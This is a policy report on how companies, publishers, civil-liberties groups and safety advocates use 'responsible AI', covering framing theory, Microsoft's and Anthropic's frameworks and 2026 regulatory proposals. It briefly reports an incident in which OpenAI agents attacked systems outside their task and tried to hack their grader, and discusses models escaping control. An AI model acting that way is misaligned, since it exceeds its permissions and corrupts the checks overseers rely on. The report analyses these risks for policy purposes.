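# Responsible AI: how rival coalitions use the label and what it does to policy

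## The phrase "responsible AI", the groups that use it, and how framing is studied

"Responsible AI" is a label for artificial intelligence that people build and use as they should. The label appeals largely because nobody campaigns for irresponsible AI, but the people who use it disagree about what it requires. Technology companies use it as a heading for their internal rules on testing and releasing products. News publishers use it when they ask for payment from developers who train models on their articles. Civil-liberties groups use it to mean limits on surveillance and on automated decisions about people. AI safety advocates use it to mean laws against catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass death or comparable damage from AI, including loss of human control over it.

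These demands mostly do not contradict one another, but they compete for ministers' attention, committee time and space in legislation. So when law-makers take up "responsible AI" in one sense, it is fair to ask what happens to the others, particularly concern about catastrophe.

### Where the phrase came from

European research policymakers were using the word "responsible" before AI companies took it up. In 2010 a new director general took over the European Commission's research department, and the department cut its staff for relations between science and the public to 40. According to one official's recollection in *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation* (Griessler, Braun and colleagues, 2023), the staff then met for a day to find a more politically useful description of their work and came up with "responsible research and innovation". In 2011 René von Schomberg, a Commission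 official, defined it as a process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that new products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. By 2014 the Commission was describing the aim as better alignment of research with society's values, and in practice it worked from five "keys": gender equality, public engagement, science education, open access and ethics. A 2021 version added the anticipation of consequences. The phrase was included in the legal text of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, alongside a science-and-society budget of €462 million.

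"Responsible AI" has a more commercial origin. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) dates the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research meant to bring their products into line with public expectations. Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, PwC and Accenture all wrote principles under it. Microsoft's principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability, and Google's and Meta's lists overlap heavily with these. None of these three lists includes payment to authors.

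A large literature on AI ethics already existed when companies adopted the word "responsible". Tollon and Vallor suggest, as one possible reason for the choice, that "ethics" sounds open-ended. It raises questions about justice, how to live and whether a product should exist at all, and it calls for people trained to ask them. "Responsible" suggests that someone has followed the right process and used the right tools, such as checklists, impact assessments and fairness benchmarks, which engineers can run themselves. The companies' actual motives may have been more mundane, but the explanation fits their later conduct. Tollon and Vallor cite earlier research by De Laat, which found that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete step to put them into practice.

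Governments then wrote the phrase into their innovation strategies, and civil-society organisations used it to demand accountability and redress for harm. In 2022 British research funders issued a call titled "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem", which led to the £15.9 million BRAID programme. Tollon and Vallor wrote their study for BRAID, so they have a stake in interpreting the term broadly and hopefully.

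Some of the label's early users have since backed away from it. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in 2023, and Microsoft laid off its "Ethics and Society" team while keeping an Office of Responsible AI. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a Paris summit statement calling for inclusive, ethical and safe AI, and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meanwhile, other groups adopted the word "responsible". News publishers used it for a campaign called "Support Responsible AI", and a safety group named itself Americans for Responsible Innovation.

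### How far the definitions differ

Academic writers often leave the term undefined too. In 2025, Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues published *Unravelling Responsible AI*, an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They searched four databases for work from 2013 to May 2024 and found 555 papers, 12 of which met their criteria. Five of the 12 never explain what they mean by responsible AI, or by responsibility in connection with AI, though they write as if the reader already knew. An earlier count cited in the review found that only five of 254 papers addressed the definition.

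Where the twelve reviews do explain themselves, "responsible" has five different meanings:

- someone is accountable when a system causes harm;
- an organisation accepts duties to society;
- developers follow a set of principles and practices;
- users know how to handle the technology sensibly;
- people have personal, professional or outside motives to follow the recommended principles.

A legislator who writes the first into law creates liability, while the fourth calls for school lessons. The twelve cover subjects from dentistry to auditing to the teaching of engineers, so the finding applies more to scholars than to lobbyists. It does show that scholars have not settled on a meaning of the phrase that a campaigner could misuse.

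*Debating Responsible AI*, a report by the polling company Ipsos, also found no consensus on the term in theory or in practice. It drew on 2023 interviews with ten British experts from universities, regulators and industry. One complained that powerful people who talk about responsible AI mean "don't worry we'll take care of it". Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common that complaint is, but it identifies a use of the label that a list of principles would hide, as a reason for outsiders to stop asking questions.

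Tollon and Vallor find that people use "responsible AI" to refer to a research agenda, a governance ambition, a type of product and a community of people. A company can therefore point to its research agenda when a critic asks about its product. Tollon and Vallor also warn that fairness, accountability and transparency are not enough, since a system could have all three and still serve an evil purpose.

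### Four coalitions

In this report, a coalition is a set of organisations that press for similar policies, whether or not they coordinate. Four coalitions matter most to the politics of the phrase "responsible AI".

AI companies were the first of these groups to adopt the phrase "responsible AI." They want to govern themselves through principles, internal reviews and product tests, under laws flexible enough to leave most choices to them. They worry most about product failures that lose them the public's trust.

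Copyright holders include news publishers, authors, artists, musicians and the bodies that represent them. They want developers to ask permission to train models on their work, and to pay and credit them for it. The harm they emphasize most is losing income and control to companies that have already taken their work.

Civil-liberties groups defend privacy, free expression and equal treatment against both the state and business. They want limits on what officials and firms may do with AI, and redress for the people it harms. Their main concerns are surveillance and discrimination. They had early evidence in 2018, when the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that facial recognition systems performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, and worst on darker-skinned women.

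Safety advocates put catastrophic risk first. They want legal duties and outside checks for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

The sharpest disagreement over priorities is between people who work on present harms and people who work on catastrophic risks. Tollon and Vallor count both as part of responsible AI, since both want to reduce harm, but describe deep divides over which issues and methods should come first. Most of the Ipsos experts thought existential risks were real but less immediate, and feared that focusing on them alone would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. One said that some people should be thinking about loss of control, but worried that policy-makers would neglect other concerns. Safety advocates can likewise claim that attention to copyright or bias crowds out catastrophic risks, and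 the same evidence would settle both claims.

### What it means to frame an issue

To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable to an audience. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a much-used article in communication research, lists four things that a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, through which reporters presented foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four. Applied to "responsible AI", they give each coalition a recognisably different phrase:

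| | AI companies | Copyright holders | Civil-liberties groups | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Products that fail or lose public trust | Developers train on creative work without permission or pay | Officials and firms use AI to watch and judge people unfairly | Frontier models could kill on a mass scale or escape human control |
| **Cause** | Weak engineering and internal process | Developers who take what they could license | Institutions that answer to nobody for the systems they use | Developers who move faster than they can test |
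| **Moral judgement** | A careful developer deserves trust | Taking work without asking is theft | Rights come before efficiency | No firm may gamble with everyone's lives |
| **Remedy** | Company principles, tests, flexible rules | Licences, payment, credit | Bans, audits, redress | Legal duties, outside testing, reporting |

The entries are simplified, and individual organisations can fit more than one column. For example, a company may fear catastrophe, and a publisher may care about privacy. But the table makes it easy to see what each frame omits, which Entman holds can matter as much as what it includes. Catastrophic risk is absent from the copyright column at every step. In the company column, it can fall under "safety", along with problems such as a chatbot giving bad advice.

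Entman gives two examples of how much this kind of selection can affect people's answers. In an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, people imagined a disease that would kill 600, and 72 percent preferred a programme certain to save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 certain to die under the safe programme, and only 22 percent chose it. The experiment compared two descriptions of identical facts, whereas the columns of the table describe different facts. A closer parallel is a survey finding that Entman takes from Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. But a survey question usually offers one frame at a time, while a legislator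 hears from all four coalitions in the same month. Entman also warns that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers.

He also cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once a frame has become part of a widely accepted term, such as "affirmative action", anyone who uses a different term risks losing credibility or not being understood. If "responsible AI" has reached that point, a group with quite different aims has good reason to adopt it.

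Entman's scheme describes messages, and sociologists of social movements have a related one that also covers getting people to act. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) restate three tasks they had set out in 1988. Diagnostic framing says what is wrong and who is to blame, prognostic framing says what to do about it, and motivational framing is the call to action. The first two match Entman's categories, while the call to action is an addition and raises further difficulties. Benford found that activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and made up for this by talking about duty. AI safety advocates also warn of the possible death of very large numbers of people, so they may well meet the same problem. A reassuring word like "responsible"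 might then help them, but it would also make their message less alarming.

Benford and Snow also stress that a diagnosis narrows the remedies that seem reasonable. Peace groups that agreed on the danger of nuclear war fought bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. The diagnoses in the table narrow the remedies in the same way. If the problem is weak engineering, the remedy is better engineering, but if it is a race between developers, somebody outside the companies has to slow it down.

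Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to AI policy in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*. They read 49 policy documents issued between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international bodies, think tanks, consultancies and civil-society groups in the EU and the United States. They found a recurring story in which a handful of large companies dominate AI and neglect what society needs, so the state and the public should take a more active part. They found little in this story on how to stop vested interests from capturing the new arrangements, or on what to do when the public cannot agree. Their method suits the study of the "responsible AI" label, but they left out responses to public consultations, where lobbyists tend to be most specific about what they want.

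### Is it one idea or several?

The four columns can look like rival answers to a single question, what responsible AI really is. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) worked out when it is right to see a dispute that way. He imagined a championship with no points and no referee, in a game something like skittles. One team bowls for speed, others for direction, height or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best, and they argue without end. Gallie thought that disputes over "art" and "democracy" work like this. Argument cannot resolve them, yet the arguments people make are perfectly respectable.

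He set five conditions. The term must express praise. What it praises must have several parts. People must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What the term praises must be open to change as circumstances change, in ways nobody can predict. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the term, and must have some appreciation of their criteria.

"Responsible AI" easily meets Gallie's first four conditions. It is a term of praise, it covers fairness, safety, privacy and more, and people rank these differently. Events also keep changing what it covers. Copyright in training data became a serious issue after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, though early corporate lists of what the term covers had ignored it. The term meets the fifth condition less clearly, because authors who leave it undefined, assuming everyone knows what it means, are not using it "both aggressively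 and defensively", as Gallie puts it.

Gallie also considers the objection that the teams are playing different games, and that one word hides two or more concepts nobody would fight over if they had separate names. He replies that the teams share a concept if their styles all descend from an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that everyone accepts as the model of how to play. It is hard to name such an exemplar for responsible AI. Professional codes for computing go back to 1966, and European research policy supplied a definition in 2011, but a publisher who asks for licence fees draws on copyright law, and a safety advocate draws on arguments about superintelligent machines. The phrase is a contested concept in the loose sense of a term of praise whose proper meaning its users dispute, but by Gallie's stricter test it looks more like several concepts under one name.

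If so, the coalitions often do not disagree. A publisher can win licence fees in the same year that a safety advocate wins mandatory testing, and neither win shows that the other side is wrong.

The shared name may help the groups that use it. Political scientists Béland and Cox call an idea a coalition magnet when it is ambiguous enough to attract groups with different interests and when policy entrepreneurs, the people who promote a particular solution, use it to bring those groups together. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. In their account, promoters first frame an idea in a new way, key figures in the policy process then make it legitimate by adopting it, and the idea finally unites people who had been at odds or engages people who had not cared.

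Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, applied the concept to childcare for small children in four countries that had come late to it. In Germany and South Korea, politicians presented public childcare as an answer to many problems at once, and employers and conservatives who might have resisted came to support it. Promoters in England tied it to several separate government priorities and those in Japan mainly to the low birth rate, and no comparable alliance formed in either country. The share of under-threes in childcare rose from 17 to 38 percent in Germany between 2005 and 2018, and from 38 to 63 percent in Korea between 2010 and 2018. England's share barely changed, at 37 percent in 2005, 40 percent in 2010 and 38 percent in 2017. Japan's doubled from 16 to 32 percent, which fits the contrast poorly, though Japan still spent less per child than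 Germany or Korea.

In the childcare case, German employers and conservatives backed the same policy for different reasons, whereas the groups that use "responsible AI" back different policies under the same label. A label like that may attract people to a conference or a letter of support, but fail to keep them together when somebody has to draft a bill.

In *Talking Past Each Other?*, Evers compared what Google, Microsoft and the European Commission said about "ethical" AI. Until 2021 they used much the same language and kept political conflict out of it. After the Commission proposed a binding AI Act that year, they openly disagreed over policy. Evers studied only two companies and does not claim that the proposal alone caused the change. The pattern is still a good reason to trust what an organisation asks for in a consultation on binding law more than what it says in its principles.

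### Four tests of crowding out

Crowding out happens when one concern loses attention, legislative text or time because another concern took it. The cause is hard to establish because concern about catastrophe can shrink for many reasons unrelated to copyright or bias. It can also benefit from being raised alongside them, if a popular demand helps a less popular one become law. There are four places to look for a loss, and each requires its own evidence.

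The idea that attention to one harm reduces attention to another is easiest to test for public concern. If it is right, people who hear about one harm should then worry less about another than similar people who heard nothing, and researchers have run survey experiments of this kind. The questions have to let people rate each harm separately. If a poll asks for the single most important risk, a larger share for one answer necessarily means a smaller share for the others. A drop in concern that lasts only an afternoon would also be weak evidence.

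Lobbying and agenda attention concern people who work in politics. Here the evidence would have to show the same organisation, committee or newsroom moving its effort from one concern to another. A surge in copyright lobbying is not evidence of such a shift if publishers paid for it with money that would never have gone to AI safety. This is hard to check in the United States, because the quarterly reports required of organisations that lobby the federal government list a total sum and the issues lobbied on, but not how much went to each issue.

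To show that another issue displaced catastrophic risk in legislation, a researcher needs drafts in which a provision on catastrophic risk weakens or disappears while a provision on the other issue is added. The researcher also needs a record connecting the two changes, such as a negotiator's account or an amendment that trades one provision for the other. Without that record, the changes may be unrelated.

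People are quickest to conclude that one policy debate has displaced another when a bill is delayed. If a bill on frontier models waits for a year while ministers argue about copyright, showing that the argument caused the delay requires evidence that the bill was ready, that the dispute held it up, and that it would otherwise have moved forward. Governments also postpone bills because of elections, because they fear a trading partner's reaction, or because they have lost interest, and a public dispute about something else gives them a convenient excuse.

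A researcher who compared two successive EU research programmes could easily conclude, wrongly, that a new slogan had pushed out "responsible research and innovation". In June 2015 Carlos Moedas, the new EU commissioner for research, announced the new slogan's three goals: open innovation, open science and openness to the world. The next research programme, Horizon Europe, began in 2021. Its legal texts barely mention responsible research and innovation, which has lost its dedicated funding line and administrative unit. Related work shares €400 million with everything else under 14 lines of action.

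The history that Griessler and colleagues reconstruct is less simple. The Commission had also left the concept out of its original proposal for Horizon 2020, before Moedas took office, and it was added only because the European Parliament asked for amendments. By 2014, before the new slogan, opinion inside the research department was turning against the concept again. When the Commission proposed Horizon Europe without a dedicated programme, supporters petitioned as before, but this time with little effect. Griessler and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the supporters themselves, who were divided, never agreed on a definition and faced hostile or indifferent colleagues. The rival slogan may have made things worse, but the Commission had already left the concept out once without it, so the second omission alone does not show that the slogan was to blame.

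## AI companies: Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Even among AI companies, "responsible" can mean different things. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 as a set of internal rules for the AI it builds or uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy covers only catastrophic risks from Anthropic's own models. Microsoft's standard applies if a chatbot makes a lonely teenager dependent on it, while Anthropic handles such problems under other rules that it does not count as part of responsible scaling.

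### What Microsoft's staff must do before a release

The Standard's goals are Microsoft's six principles, which include fairness and accountability. Hardly anyone would object to these principles, so the Standard's requirements for employees are more interesting.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams rebuilt the Standard in the past year. One chapter covers the AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. The development chapter separates models, the platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Some requirements apply to all three, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and products that hold personal conversations.

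Microsoft's product teams follow steps taken from a voluntary framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A team must first work out whether any of its technology's capabilities or intended uses call for extra checks. It then measures the risks, partly through red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and reduces them with filters, access limits and documentation. Before release, central reviewers check whether the team has dealt with the risks. They separately review what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses, which could affect someone's legal position or life chances, injure people or threaten human rights. A Responsible AI Council, co-led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, meets quarterly to oversee the programme.

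From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses. Around 30 percent of each group involved agents. Many companies with AI principles do nothing comparable. But these counts do not measure how strict the reviewers were. To judge that, an outsider would want to know how often reviewers stopped a product and whether an executive then overruled them.

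Microsoft was late to add catastrophic risk to its version of responsible AI. In February 2025 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers model capabilities that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 clarified how Microsoft tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, though Microsoft says the update did not change its operational policy. The rebuilt Standard treats frontier risks as one scenario alongside agents and emotional dependence, so the broad "responsible AI" label includes catastrophic risk without giving it special priority.

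The company is open about what it gains, calling trust "a key adoption enabler". It worries that prescriptive regulation could slow adoption, but also that gaps in regulation could undermine trust.

### How Anthropic's thresholds work

A capability threshold is an ability that would make a developer's existing safeguards inadequate once a model had it. Anthropic's policy paired each threshold with stronger safeguards, and its early versions grouped these into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the 2024 version. All models of the time had to meet ASL-2, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous abilities. By the spring of 2025 the policy had four main thresholds:

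| If a model could... | Anthropic had to have... |
|---|---|
| give serious help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
| substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| fully automate entry-level AI research | a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, plus ASL-3 security |
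| dramatically speed up AI development | security beyond ASL-3 |

ASL-3 has two parts. The deployment part is meant to stop customers misusing the model. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the four layers it planned in 2024: checks on who gets what access, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a rapid response when somebody finds a way round the filters. The security part is meant to stop thieves copying the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic's plans included requiring several people to approve access and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

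The thresholds work only if the tests for them are sound, and Anthropic runs those tests itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had caused no more than minimal risk. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

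### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In the main promise of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause. It introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. The new approach also shows in the document's structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and puts the ASLs in another appendix. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains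 free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it, though a company has that freedom without any policy.

Anthropic also tightened some provisions in April 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and help choose its board, can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The company also made the threshold for AI research more exact, so that it now refers to AI that doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024, not merely the productivity of researchers. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

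| | Microsoft's Standard | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms covered** | Unfair treatment, unreliable products, loss of privacy, exclusion, emotional dependence and, for frontier models, large-scale threats to public safety | Chemical and biological weapons, runaway AI research, models that sabotage or escape control |
| **Harms left out** | Unpaid use of authors' work | Bias, loss of privacy, unpaid use of authors' work, everyday errors |
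| **Who decides** | Central reviewers, under a council of executives | Anthropic's leadership, with the board and the trust as a check |
| **Outside scrutiny** | Joint work with government institutes and universities | Reviewers of Risk Reports, approved by the trust |

In both cases, only people who work for the company or hold a position it created can enforce the rules, so customers and people who live near its data centres cannot.

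### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it ethics washing when a company offers voluntary standards in place of law. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made this charge in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). He wrote that governments can leave "responsible practices" voluntary, pass moderate laws that require technical adjustments but hardly affect profits, or pass restrictive laws that curb or ban a technology. He argued that companies accept the first two options and oppose the third, and that corporate talk of ethical AI makes this position possible. The charge could be true even of a company that kept all its promises.

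The cruder claim that voluntary standards prevent regulation has not held up well. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they do not. In 2023, only Anthropic could enforce its own framework. Laws have since influenced company frameworks too, and Microsoft updated its Frontier Governance Framework in 2026 partly to fit new regulations.

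Ochigame's version does better. SB 53 made frameworks compulsory but left most of their content to the developers. It contains no duty to pause, and it had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic gave up its own duty to pause. The legislators thus adopted the least burdensome part of the policy, documentation and reporting, and left out the pause, which could have made a company lose its lead.

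Companies have weakened other commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. It had earlier extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, reasonably arguing that rushed tests are worse. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to make these changes, and neither did Google when it dropped its promise on AI weapons.

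Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different account of what voluntary standards are for, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and it explains why "responsible" is a useful word for an employer. But the same competition puts pressure on any promise that slows a company down, and Amodei himself says good examples were not enough.

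### The companies ask for binding rules

In June 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. On television, Clark compared the situation to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar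 but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk agreed within about an hour, OpenAI's Sam Altman by 12.30 p.m. and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m., though Hassabis noted that the details still needed work.

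Washington did not act on the companies' request for legislation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to him. On 29 September the companies instead signed another voluntary standard, an accord at the White House. Ochigame's theory would not lead one to expect the government to be more reluctant than the companies.

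What Anthropic was asking for in private is more awkward for it. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
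- The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would test the models, and the companies could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the results.
- The bill would override some state AI laws.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that two House members had already proposed, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text only put the company's published framework into legal language, at policymakers' request, and left out ideas that were still too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable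 and Troubling*, answered that people who circulate a bill are circulating what they want. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because legislators often start from the text they have, and a company that offers a weak bill can expect an even weaker one in return. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised a revision.

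### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives their content:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, under a defined procedure.
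3. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside every frontier company.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

This differs greatly from the October draft. The government could act on an "unacceptable risk to the public" without showing that the risk was imminent or quantifying it, and it could act on models that a company had never released. Amodei is asking for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days in Anthropic's own rule. He also reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that self-regulation cannot be a complete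 solution because a single company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

Other companies spoke up within hours of Amodei. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The proposal resembles Anthropic's 2023 policy, extended to every company. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

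These requests mostly concern catastrophic risk. Amodei's five principles do not include bias, privacy or payment to authors. That omission does not show that Congress is paying less attention to those issues, since bills on copyright are pending in committee, as are bills on AI "kill switches".

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. In September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that a refusal would prove the whole thing was a bid for capture. In October he criticized the leaked bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic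 operations as a frontier model, and that Sacks expected this threshold eventually to "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November he argued that assessments, audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that they make no sense for the many small custom models businesses now use.

The argument about fixed costs is a good one, but it concerns which firms a law should cover. Sacks himself conceded in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more firms every year, but the law could raise it over time. California's SB 53 instead reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. VandeHei and Allen report a different answer from safety advocates, who say that small models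 are dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. That may be true, but it does not help Amodei against Sacks, because it is a reason to impose the costs on small firms as well.

Anthropic has partly taken up the September dare, with its resident evaluators, its 14-day wait and the postponed training run. These steps burden Anthropic itself, and a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have no reason to take them before any law required it. However, Sacks could point to the claim in Amodei's September essay that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all companies slow down together, the leaders keep their lead. The waiting period would bind the leaders most, but a limit on the whole industry's pace might also hold back a firm that was catching up, depending on rules that nobody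 has drafted yet.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, has a similar complaint but a different remedy. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he objects that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up political committees to fund the politicians who pass them. He does not expect Congress ever to "bite the hand that feeds it", and looks to a president and cabinet to break the pattern. Unlike Sacks, who fears rules that are too heavy for small companies, Massie expects rules that suit the industry at consumers' expense. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

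The leaked bill supports Massie more than Sacks, because safety advocates mainly objected to how little it would have let the government do. On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that he had not read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that some congressional offices had asked for the language. If so, Anthropic did not push the bill on an unwilling Congress. The request also confirms part of what Massie said, because legislators went to an AI company for the wording of a law about AI companies.

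## Copyright holders: the news publishers' "Support Responsible AI" campaign

On 7 April 2025 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body for more than 2,200 newspaper, magazine and digital publishers, launched an advertising campaign called "Support Responsible AI". Its main aim was to persuade the US government to make technology companies pay for the journalism they use. Microsoft's and Anthropic's own rules do not cover payment to authors.

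### The ads and the three demands

The News/Media Alliance asked its members to run one of four ads, available from its *Ads* (2025) download page, between 7 and 13 April. Participation was voluntary. The Alliance announced that hundreds of publishers had joined, though its staff relied on newspapers to email them for an accurate count, according to WNA News' *Alliance campaign ads about AI theft now available*. The Verge, in a report reposted by beSpacific as *Major publishers call on the US government to 'Stop AI Theft'*, named the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Guardian and Vox Media among the participants. TechSpot added The Atlantic, the Seattle Times and Axel Springer, which owns Politico. Vox Media, The Atlantic, the Guardian and Axel Springer already had licensing deals with OpenAI, which helps explain why the ads demanded payment rather than an end to training.

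The ads were red and white, with headlines such as "Stop AI Theft", "AI Steals From You Too" and "Keep Watch on AI". The text at the bottom included the lines "Stealing is un-American" and "Tell Washington to make Big Tech pay for the content it takes." A link and a QR code led to the campaign's website, where the Alliance urged readers to contact their representatives.

The launch announcement, the News/Media Alliance's *News Media Publishers Run Coordinated Ad Campaign Urging Washington to Protect Content*, contains three demands:

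- The government should require technology companies to pay creators fairly.
- It should make AI companies disclose and credit the sources behind AI-generated content.
- It should stop monopolies from using coercive and anti-competitive practices. The Alliance's main complaint here is about companies that tie AI to search, so that a publisher who refuses the first risks vanishing from the second.

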